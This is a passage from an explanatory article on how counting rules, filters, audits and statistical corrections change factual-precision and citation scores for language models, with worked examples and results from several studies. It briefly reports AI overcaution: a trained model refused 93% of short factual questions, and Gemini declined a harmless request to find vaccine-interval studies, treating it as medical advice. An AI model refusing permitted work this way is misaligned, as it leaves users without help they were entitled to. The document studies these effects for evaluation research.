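|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 24 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misses a third of claims evenly | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Misses a third of claims, including most of the unsupported ones | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Finds all claims, adds 10 opinions, 2 of them accepted | 26 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

When K equals T, F1@K equals factual precision, so a median K hides a loss of claims that is even across models. It doesn't hide the loss if the filter misses more of one model's claims, because all models share one K and that model's T will fall below it. A fixed K doesn't change with the filter, but it can lower a model's score for claims the filter missed. In the third row, a fixed K leaves the score too low even though factual precision is too high. Comparing F1@K figures from two different filters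 is therefore risky unless the evaluators also report S, T and K.

### All-or-nothing scores

If a response passes only when all its checked claims are supported, dropping claims can raise the pass rate but never lower it. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A response with 20 checked claims passes 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If the filter drops eight of them at random, the pass rate rises to 78% (0.98¹²). Factual precision would average 98% in both cases.

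For a response with n verifiable claims and m unverifiable statements, the same assumptions give:

pass rate = [1 − (1 − g)·b]ⁿ × [1 − f·(1 − u)]ᵐ

Recall on supported claims, a, doesn't appear in this formula, because leaving out a supported claim can't change a pass into a fail. Unverifiable statements can lower the pass rate a lot. Suppose the filter finds all 20 claims but the response also contains five opinions. If the filter lets through 10% of opinions and the verifier rejects 80% of those, the pass rate falls from 67% to 44%.

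Real errors are not independent, and a response about an obscure person may contain several. If a filter drops one of four false claims, the response still fails, so missed claims will usually raise the pass rate by less than this calculation suggests. The error can still be larger for whole responses than for individual claims. On summaries of media interviews, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points, and the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points.

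### Auditing what the filter discarded

People can correct a score by labelling a random sample of the statements as supported, unsupported or unverifiable, as long as the sample includes some that the filter discarded. They should not see the pipeline's decisions while labelling. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems that suggest non-existent items, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the automatic judge's verdict and so nudged the labeller towards agreeing with it.

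In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 statements, the filter passes 4,350 and the verifier accepts 87% of those, so the published score is 87%.

| | Passed | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 4,350 | 5,650 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Supported | 174 | 45 |
| Unsupported | 22 | 27 |
| Unverifiable | 4 | 128 |

The two samples of 200 represent groups of different sizes, 4,350 passed statements and 5,650 discarded ones, so their percentages must be weighted by group size. The auditors found support for 87% of the passed sample and 22.5% of the discarded sample, which gives an estimated 0.87 × 4,350 + 0.225 × 5,650 ≈ 5,056 supported statements. They judged 98% and 36% of the samples verifiable, which gives an estimated 0.98 × 4,350 + 0.36 × 5,650 ≈ 6,297 verifiable statements. The corrected factual precision is 5,056 / 6,297, or 80.3%.

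The audit also explains the seven-point difference. About 3,785 of the estimated 5,056 supported claims passed the filter, so a is about 0.75. The same ratio for unsupported claims is about 0.39. The 87% row in the earlier table uses these values.

Sampling groups separately and weighting them by size is an old survey technique called stratification. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of it as the starting point for evaluating language models. Evaluators group the responses by automatic score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and average the human labels using the groups' weights. The audit above needs one extra step because it divides one estimate by another.

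That division also affects the margin of error. A standard approximation gives each audited statement a value of 1 − 0.803 if it is supported, −0.803 if it is unsupported and 0 if it is unverifiable. The variance of these values is about 0.098 in the passed sample and 0.092 in the discarded one. The passed group makes up 0.435 of all statements, the discarded group 0.565, and verifiable statements 0.630, so:

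standard error = √(0.435² × 0.098 / 200 + 0.565² × 0.092 / 200) / 0.630 ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 75% to 85%. The published 87% is outside it.

This calculation assumes the audited statements are independent, which is reasonable if they come from different answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* audited at most one statement per answer. If auditors label several statements from one answer, they can resample whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method for reviews of 82 scientific papers. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

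Weighting matters most when the audit sample deliberately over-represents some verdicts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* audited 300 claims, balanced between those VeriScore had accepted and those it had rejected. On the claims where both annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, and agreed with VeriScore on 84% overall. If VeriScore accepts only 35% of claims, as it did for the base model's biographies, these rates imply that agreement would be about 76% and that the evidence supports about 57% of the claims, rather than 35%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from several models and two kinds of prompt. The audit also covered only claims that VeriScore had extracted, so it can't show what the filter missed.

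The filter often discards whole sentences, and one sentence may contain several claims, so auditors of the discarded text have to split it by the same rules as the extractor. Otherwise, the weights will mix sentences with claims. Auditors also need a definition of "verifiable", and two teams with different definitions will arrive at different corrected scores.

### Using the automatic verdicts as well

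The audit above uses the verifier's verdicts only to calculate the published score. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. It takes the average of all the automatic verdicts and subtracts their average error in the audited sample:

corrected share = automatic share in all statements − (automatic share − human share in the audit)

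Suppose the verifier accepts 87.3% of the 4,350 passed statements. In the audited 200, it accepts 176 (88%), the auditors find 174 (87%) supported, and the two disagree about eight statements. The corrected share for the passed group is 87.3% − (88% − 87%) = 86.3%. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for the human labels alone, because the verifier and auditors disagree about so few statements.

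This benefit requires a reasonably good verifier. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the interval wider than one based only on human labels, and adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately within each group, which helps when a verifier is better at some kinds of answer than others. For example, it may easily confirm a correct answer that appears in Wikipedia but find nothing that refutes a wrong one.

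Stratification may already provide most of the benefit. After Liu and colleagues divided responses into ten groups by automatic score, the best fixed correction of this type reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. They also tried using early human labels to decide where to collect more. On one dataset, this improved the estimates for most systems, but ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value only 88% to 94% of the time.

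None of these methods helps with discarded statements that never reached the verifier. An evaluator could run the verifier on them too, but would first need an extractor that turns them into claims.

### Can evaluators reuse old error rates?

Auditing every new set of answers is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the error rates once and apply them elsewhere. The Rogan–Gladen correction does this. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a verifier,

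corrected share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and specificity here is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If it accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, and its overall acceptance rate is 69%, the corrected share is (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 65%.

The correction also works for a filter, but it only estimates the share of sentences that are verifiable. The VeriScore-like filter passes 43.5% of the 1,000 sentences. With its sensitivity (filter recall) of 0.678 and specificity of 0.979, the formula gives 0.414 / 0.657 = 63%, which is the correct share. Estimating how many of the missed claims were supported requires separate values for a and b, and therefore an audit that includes unsupported claims.

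A small denominator makes the corrected figure unstable. For SAFE's filter, the denominator is 0.995 + 0.065 − 1 = 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in the share of sentences passed moves the corrected figure by about 17 points. Too few labels can also make it unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate used only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

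Researchers disagree about when to prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples when the human-labelled items are a random sample of the evaluation set. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the new data, whereas Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Chen and colleagues' result therefore applies to a fresh random audit, and Lee and colleagues' to labels collected earlier on other answers.

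But error rates often differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, the denominator in the formula was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler found that applying one set of error rates to both models can rank the worse one higher with high statistical confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, this shared correction could be less accurate than no correction.

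A verifiability filter is likely to have the same problem, since a model's output is easier to filter when it states clear, separate facts than when it mixes facts with advice. The error rates measured on BingCheck therefore can't safely be used to correct another model's score, and a fair comparison needs an audit of each system.

Two separate audits like the one above would estimate the difference between two systems to within about 7 points. Narrowing this to 3 points with human labels alone would take about 2,000 labels per system. How much labelling the automatic verdicts save depends on their accuracy. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if the true score is 80% and the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well, it must be right about 89% of the time before a Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes more precise than averaging the same number of human labels. None of the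 seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers reached the required accuracy, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

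## How far do scores move when the counting rules change?

The calculations in the last section used assumed error rates. Several research groups have instead scored a fixed set of real answers under more than one rule. In many of these comparisons, changing the rule moved a model's score by more than the gap between models.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* has the widest range of such results. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, with five versions of it trained by methods meant to improve factuality. All six models wrote about 490 biographies and answered about 250 factual requests from the Alpaca-Fact set. The researchers scored the responses with VeriScore and then varied the counting rules.

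### True but irrelevant claims

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The researchers had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant and recalculated factual precision.

| Model | Biographies | Biographies, relevance filter | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
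| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

FAITH's answers were often a single word, so they had little room for irrelevant claims. The other five models lost 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, where their scores had been within about 4 points of each other. Among these five, the base model fell from first to fourth on biographies, and FactGRPO fell from first to joint last on Alpaca-Fact. Most of these models scored too close together under either rule for their order to mean much.

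A relevance filter can remove an irrelevant claim from the calculation, as SAFE does, or leave it in T but not credit it. The paper doesn't state which rule it used, but its counts suggest the second. On Alpaca-Fact, the base model averaged 29.4 claims per answer, of which 19.9 were supported by the evidence and 15.9 were both supported and relevant. Requiring relevance therefore reduced the number of credited claims by 20%, and factual precision fell by 21%. For the other four models with long answers, the two percentages also match to within about 1.5 points, as expected if S shrinks and T stays the same.

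The match is looser on biographies, where the base model lost 12% of its credited claims and 19% of its factual precision. This is probably because the researchers calculated precision for each answer and then averaged the results, so a short biography made up mostly of general remarks can lose its whole score while losing only a few claims.

Removing irrelevant claims from T would have given a very different result. If the base model's Alpaca-Fact averages came from a single answer, its factual precision would be 19.9 / 29.4, or 68%. Removing the four irrelevant supported claims from S alone lowers it to 54%, while removing them from both S and T gives 15.9 / 25.4, or 63%. The second rule would also remove irrelevant unsupported claims from T, and removing just two of those would bring the score back to 68%.

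If irrelevant claims stay in T, the score is the share of all claims that are both supported and relevant, so digressions lower it. If they are removed from T, the score is the share of relevant claims that are supported, and digressions don't affect it. Two papers could therefore both report "relevance-filtered precision" but have scores that can't be compared because they used different rules.

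The reported drops are also too large, because the relevance judge removed too much. In the paper's audit of 300 claims, where the two annotators agreed on relevance, the judge was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the 55% rate held for the supported claims in ordinary answers, the base model's drop on Alpaca-Fact would be about 7 points instead of 13. The annotators followed fairly strict rules, which required them to label a claim irrelevant if it added detail the prompt hadn't asked for or if they were unsure. More lenient rules would probably have justified even fewer removals.

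### Answers with no claims

Leaving out answers without claims raises FAITH's factual precision on Alpaca-Fact from 0.101 to 0.781, which implies that only about 32 of its 248 answers contained any claim. The method trains on short reference answers, and it cut the model's average biography from 274 words to 3. The higher figure shows that FAITH is usually right when it asserts something, but it rests on a few very short answers. It isn't sensible to compare either figure with that of a base model that averages 29 claims per answer.

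Counting only the questions a model attempts can make a loss look like a gain. KnowRL's developers reported accuracy this way on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the test with 500 questions. By the developers' measure, training raised accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the trained model refused 93% of the questions, compared with 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Over all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.4%.

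Refusals also affect scores for long answers. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. Like FActScore, it left refusals out of the average. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost 10% of the hardest prompts, and its factual precision on the rest was 73.8%. Counting its refusals as zeros would lower that to about 67%.

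Only some of those refusals deserved a zero. Asked to recommend restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, Gemini replied with questions about cuisine and budget, while GPT-4o made up a list. But Gemini also declined to find studies on the interval between COVID vaccine doses because it treated the request as one for medical advice. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged about a quarter of Gemini's refusals unjustified. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score at least lets readers apply either convention.

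### The choice of K

VeriScore sets K to a median across the tested models, so a model's F1@K depends on which other models are tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored one set of biographies using the K values that different groups of models would have produced.

| Models used to set K | K | Base model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, five of them versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
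| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

From the top row to the bottom, the base model's F1@K falls by a quarter and FAITH's falls by almost four fifths. The base model's answers and their factual precision are the same in every row. The first group's median is so low because five of its twelve members give very short answers.

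These three models rank in the same order in every row, but whether a gain is statistically significant can depend on K. With K at 20 and the relevance filter on, FactGRPO scored 0.017 higher than the base model on biographies, the only significant gain by any method with long answers. Adding one more FactGRPO model to the group would have raised K to 23, and the gain would no longer have been significant. The researchers kept K at 20 so that one extra model would not change the other models' scores.

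Other researchers object to using K at all. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, point out that using a single K for all questions overestimates how well answers cover simple questions and underestimates how well they cover complex ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that what the tested models usually write can't show how many facts a good answer needs. Both groups replace K with a list of reference facts and measure how many of them an answer includes.

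A reference list is better for catching an answer that misses the point. In one example from *VeriFact*, a user asks why English is not the official language of the United States, and the model replies only that the country has no official language. Every claim in the answer is supported, but the answer covers just 34% of the reference facts.

Researchers still have to choose what goes on the list, however. Liu and colleagues built some of their lists from the answers of four language models and others from popular answers on Reddit. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts in the first kind of list, which included facts from its own answers, and 17% of those in the second. The two kinds of list were for different questions, so the gap has more than one cause, but it is far wider than any gap that changing K produced for a model with long answers.

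### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

VeriScore's human study found 176 supported claims, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The share that counts as factual depends almost entirely on what happens to those 135:

| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 176 / 320 | 55% |
| Count as half right | (176 + 67.5) / 320 | 76% |
| Leave out | 176 / 185 | 95% |

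If the annotators judged the other claims correctly, the true share is between 55% and 97%. VeriScore uses the first rule, which is the most pessimistic. Leaving out the inconclusive claims is probably too generous. Often nobody has written about an invented detail, so a search finds nothing to contradict it, and false claims are therefore likely to be more common among the inconclusive claims than among the rest.

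Some claims are inconclusive because they are too vague. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, without identifying the review. Other claims combine things that no single source connects. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, so a program reading search snippets can't settle the claim, though a historian might be able to.

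*FactBench* has a separate label for these cases. Its pipeline, VERIFY, first sorts the pieces of an answer by type, keeps only facts and claims, and then marks each one supported, unsupported or undecidable. Undecidable pieces count half in its hallucination score:

H = (U + 0.5 × I) / √T

U is the number of unsupported pieces, I the number of undecidable ones and T the total. The weight of one half came from a check of 570 undecidable pieces, 57% of which were factual. If 57% of VeriScore's 135 inconclusive claims were also factual, about 79% of its 320 claims would be true. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different claims and searches.

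The 57% is also an average over four models. Of the undecidable pieces, 68% were factual for GPT-4o but only 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. Counting each undecidable piece as half correct therefore slightly underrates GPT-4o, and counting them all as failures, as *FactBench*'s factual precision does, underrates it more.

That rule seems to explain why, in *FactBench*, Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower factual precision than the much smaller 70B version (68.6% against 70.1% on the hardest prompts). Fatahi Bayat and colleagues traced this to the larger model's adjectives. Both models recommended the same handbook for Debian, an operating system. The 70B model called it a guide to the basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The 405B model called it "a solid foundation", which VERIFY marked as undecidable. The filter failed to remove this opinion, so it lowered the model's score. The 405B model had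 the highest share of undecidable pieces of the four models but a relatively low share of unsupported ones, so leaving out the undecidable pieces would probably have made its precision at least as high as the 70B model's.

Adding context to a claim can change its verdict, even though the model's answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE had dropped the condition from a statement that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting it for jewellery. When annotators restored the missing context in claims like this, 24.9% received a different verdict. Supported verdicts became much less common, and contradicted ones more common. In a separate random sample, about 13% of SAFE's claims were incomplete, so repairing them all might change roughly 3% of verdicts.

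Some claims that a quick check leaves unresolved can evidently be settled with more work, so a more thorough search leaves fewer claims inconclusive. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked reports that AI research agents had written in the specialists' own fields. Working alone, they were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers. Four in five of those claims contained errors, so rejecting every claim would have been more accurate. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of judging evidence that AI checkers had offered against the existing labels.

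*DeepFact* separates "inconclusive" from "contradictory", but it labels whole sentences, and one inconclusive part makes the whole sentence inconclusive. This is much stricter than counting individual claims. If each sentence has three claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported by the evidence, only about 73% of sentences will be fully supported.

### Web search or Wikipedia

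A claim can also become unsupported when the evaluator checks it against a different source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked its biography claims a second time, with the same verifier but only the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence. The base model's factual precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models with long answers also lost about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims web search had supported. Nearly everything Wikipedia supported was also supported by web search, so the main difference is that the articles contain less information.

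Part of the drop comes from the search method. The program searched 25-word passages for matching keywords, which can miss a fact that the article states in different words. Where the two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 78% of the verdicts that Wikipedia did not support a claim and 76% of the verdicts that it did.

Changing the source also changed the ranking. FactGRPO's factual precision was slightly below the base model's with web search but significantly above it with Wikipedia, so a researcher who had used only Wikipedia could have reported that the training worked. Comparisons between models can hold with both sources, though. In a separate test, FactAlign's original model beat its base model by 2.7 points of F1@100 with web search and 3.1 with Wikipedia.

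Searching for the whole question retrieves different evidence from searching for each claim. Jafari and colleagues retrieved a few documents per question and checked every claim against those. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same base model, had a factual precision of 8.0% on their biographies, which also relied on Wikipedia. This shows how low a score can go when the evidence is limited, though it is not a fixed-output comparison because the people and the answers were different.

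*FactBench* has a comparison in which all the rules change at once. Four pipelines scored the same answers, which the models wrote in 2024. These are the factual precision figures for the hardest prompts:

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5% | 64.7% | 84.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3% | 65.8% | 82.8% | 70.1% |
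| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 64.8% | 83.8% | 68.6% |

Each model's score varies by 26 to 30 points across pipelines, while the models differ by only 2 to 7 points within a pipeline. Three pipelines rank GPT-4o first, but FActScore puts Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead.

The pipelines differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in scores to any one rule. FActScore has no filter and checks claims against Wikipedia. Factcheck-GPT has the highest scores partly because it relies on the checking model's own memory when it finds no evidence, whereas VERIFY would label the claim undecidable. VERIFY also ran on a different language model from the other three.

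Scores for short answers depend on the judge too. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed. The base model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. The two methods that had scored much worse than the base model still did.

### How much of the text counts?

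Even under fixed counting rules, a score can cover most of one answer and almost none of another. For each task, this table lists the claims per sentence that Song and colleagues found in GPT-4's answers, the K they used, and GPT-4o's F1@K if the main comparison included the task.

| Task | Claims per sentence | K | GPT-4o, F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 | – | – |
| Prompts shared by ChatGPT users | 0.92 | 11 | 51.5 |
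| Everyday questions from Reddit | 1.71 | 21 | 71.7 |
| History questions from Reddit | 1.90 | 21 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 | 56.7 |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 2.24 | 32 | 86.7 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 | 24 | 70.9 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story contained about one claim. Its factual precision would usually be either 0% or 100%, and that score wouldn't measure the other 33 sentences.

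One sentence can contain several claims, so the number of claims per sentence doesn't give the share of sentences that count toward a score. A rough conversion is possible using the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, where VeriScore passed about 40% of the sentences and found an average of nearly three claims in each one it passed. If passed sentences elsewhere contain as many claims, a score for the shared ChatGPT prompts would rest on about a third of the sentences, and a score for the book continuations on about 80%.

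The gap between GPT-4o's 51.5 on the shared prompts and its 70.9 on the book continuations therefore reflects what the scores cover as well as how accurate the text was. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a small open-weight model, ranked first on the shared prompts with 54.8, although its average over the six scored tasks was 51.5 and GPT-4o's was 66.5. With only 50 prompts per task, chance may explain some of this unusual ranking.

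When answers differ in length, the score can also depend on whether we average by answer or by claim. VeriScore averages by answer, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with thirty. Averaging by claim gives long answers more weight. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the base model's biographies have a factual precision of 35% by answer. Dividing the average number of supported claims by the average number of claims gives the precision by claim, which is about 44%. FLAME scores slightly lower than the base model by answer and slightly higher by claim.

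### Counting only the important claims

All these rules give a wrong answer to the user's question the same weight as a wrong background detail. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens if only the important claims count. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether the claim is true. The paper's metric, VITAL, then calculates factual precision for the vital claims alone.

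They tested it on answers to 6,733 questions, and on copies of those answers in which GPT-4o had falsified the most important fact. For a question about which tribe the Native American leader Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer names the Sioux instead of the Apache and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Answers | All claims | Vital claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with one answer, original | 82.6% | 72.8% |
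| Questions with one answer, key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended questions, original | 83.6% | 82.7% |
| Open-ended questions, key fact falsified | 78.8% | 75.4% |

For questions with one answer, falsifying the key fact lowers ordinary factual precision by 6 points and VITAL's by 24. About four of the 22 claims in a typical answer were vital, so the other 18 mostly offset the mistake in the ordinary score. For open-ended questions, such as a request for a biography, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital, and changing the rule made little difference to scores. In these answers it is hard to say which facts are more important, such as whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

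For questions with one answer, the original answers also lose 10 points under the new rule. Background claims are often easy (one answer's first claim was that a song is a song), and they raise the ordinary score. Leaving them out makes the score more sensitive to errors that matter, but the score then depends on a few claims and on which claims GPT-4o labels as important.

An evaluator could keep every claim and give the vital ones more weight. If a vital claim counts w times as much as any other, factual precision becomes

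P = (w × Sᵥ + Sₒ) / (w × Tᵥ + Tₒ)

where Sᵥ and Tᵥ are the supported and total vital claims, and Sₒ and Tₒ are the same counts for the others. Applying this to the average counts for questions with one answer gives approximate scores for different weights:

| Weight of a vital claim | Original answers | Key fact falsified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 11 points |
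| 10 | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| Only vital claims count | 73% | 49% | 24 points |

No row is the correct one. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but they considered this unrealistic because it assumes every claim matters more than the next one on the list. They leave the choice of weights open and suggest basing it on what users care about, which may vary with the type of question.

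Counting only important facts raises completeness scores. When Wanner and colleagues checked which reference facts an answer included, the original answers to single-answer questions covered 28% of all the facts but 52% of the vital ones. These same answers score lower on accuracy when only important claims count. Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for how central it was to the topic, and also found that models cover the most important facts better than the full set.

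## Which statements need support in grounding and citation tests?

Chatbots that search the web usually cite pages, so an evaluator can check each cited sentence against its source. When a sentence has no citation, the evaluator has to decide whether it needed one. This decision is also a filter, and it can change a citation score as much as a verifiability filter changes factual precision.

### Verification-worthy sentences

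In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four commercial products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. For each answer, one of 34 crowdworkers removed the sentences that needed no citation and then judged whether the cited pages supported the rest. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each product, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, so the scores are out of date.

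A sentence is "verification-worthy" under the guidelines' definition if it is about the external world, however obvious it seems. "The sky is blue" needs a citation because models can be wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. Even a claim that is almost impossible to check needs one, and the guidelines' example is how many breaths the basketball player LeBron James took in February 2023. Only questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and sentences about the speaker are exempt.

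This definition includes some statements that other filters leave out. "Thanksgiving dinners usually taste bad" needs a citation here, but VeriScore's prompt would exclude it as an opinion. The definition also exempts some statements that other filters keep, such as "I believe that the moon landing was staged", because it describes the belief of an unknown speaker. Without "I believe that", the same statement needs a citation. Ni and colleagues would count both versions, since they include any statement that explicitly presents a fact.

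The main score is citation recall:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / verification-worthy sentences

Despite its name, citation recall is most like factual precision, with the cited pages as the evidence, and is unrelated to the recall term in F1@K. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation to a page that supports only part of a sentence counts if the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does. For example, if a sentence says that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one page supports only the first claim and another only the second, both citations count.

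The annotation software automatically marked every cited sentence as verification-worthy, so annotators could remove only uncited sentences. An uncited sentence can never count as supported, so removing one reduces the denominator of citation recall but not the numerator. A screenshot of the software shows a four-sentence answer about recycling in which two sentences have citations. If both citations support their sentences, citation recall is 2/4 when the annotator keeps the uncited opening, "Yes, recycling should be made mandatory", and 2/3 when the annotator removes it.

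| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Perplexity.ai has the highest citation recall and Bing Chat the highest citation precision. YouChat scores far worse on recall than on precision because it often gave no citation, which lowers only recall. NeevaAI declined to answer almost 23% of the queries, which makes its scores harder to compare with the others.

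Average citation recall was 58.5% on Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer, but 44.3% on the essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the search engines found no page that directly answered an essay question and so wrote sentences without support. The definition of "verification-worthy" may also contribute, because it covers most opinions about the world and essays contain more opinion. A filter that removed these opinions would probably narrow the gap.

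Relevance isn't part of the definition. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. Those statements count as supported even though they don't answer the question. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four engines but the lowest usefulness ratings.

Three annotators each labelled a sample of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed on whether a sentence was verification-worthy 94.6% of the time. This is higher than the roughly 87% for Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, but agreement is easier when nearly every sentence belongs to one class. If annotators kept 95% of sentences, they would agree on about 90% by chance, and alpha would be only 0.43. If they kept 90%, alpha would be 0.70. The 94.6% may also include sentences with citations, for which the software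 gave annotators no choice of label.

### One answer under three rules

Here is the invented Curie answer again, with two citations added:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 (page A). She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry (page B). She moved to Paris in 1895. Her life is an inspiration to us all. You should visit her museum in Warsaw.

Suppose that both pages fully support their sentences.

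| Sentences that count | Supported | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Every verifiable sentence | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Only sentences with a citation | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The 100% score describes the citations accurately but leaves out the answer's only false claim, the date of Curie's move to Paris. An all-or-nothing test would pass the answer if it counted only cited sentences and fail it under the other two rules. Liu and colleagues' definition would probably give 50%, because the remark about Curie's inspiring life resembles the one about Thanksgiving dinners, while the advice is close to a command.

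Adding a citation to a sentence can also cause that sentence to be scored. Suppose the model cites the museum's website for the advice. The website shows that the museum exists but not that anyone should visit it, so a strict annotator would mark the sentence as unsupported. The score for cited sentences would then fall from 100% to 67%, even though the new citation is useful to a reader.

### The "no_rad" label in FACTS Grounding

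FACTS Grounding, the Google test in which a model must answer from a supplied document, needs no citations because there is only one source. Its judges must still decide which sentences the document should support. Jacovi and colleagues wrote and compared seven prompt templates for this task.

Two of the templates, JSON and JSON (alt), named after their output format, ask the judge to label each sentence "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" or "no_rad". The no_rad label is for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. In the JSON template's example, the document says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the document doesn't mention prices, while "Enjoy your fruit!" is labeled no_rad.

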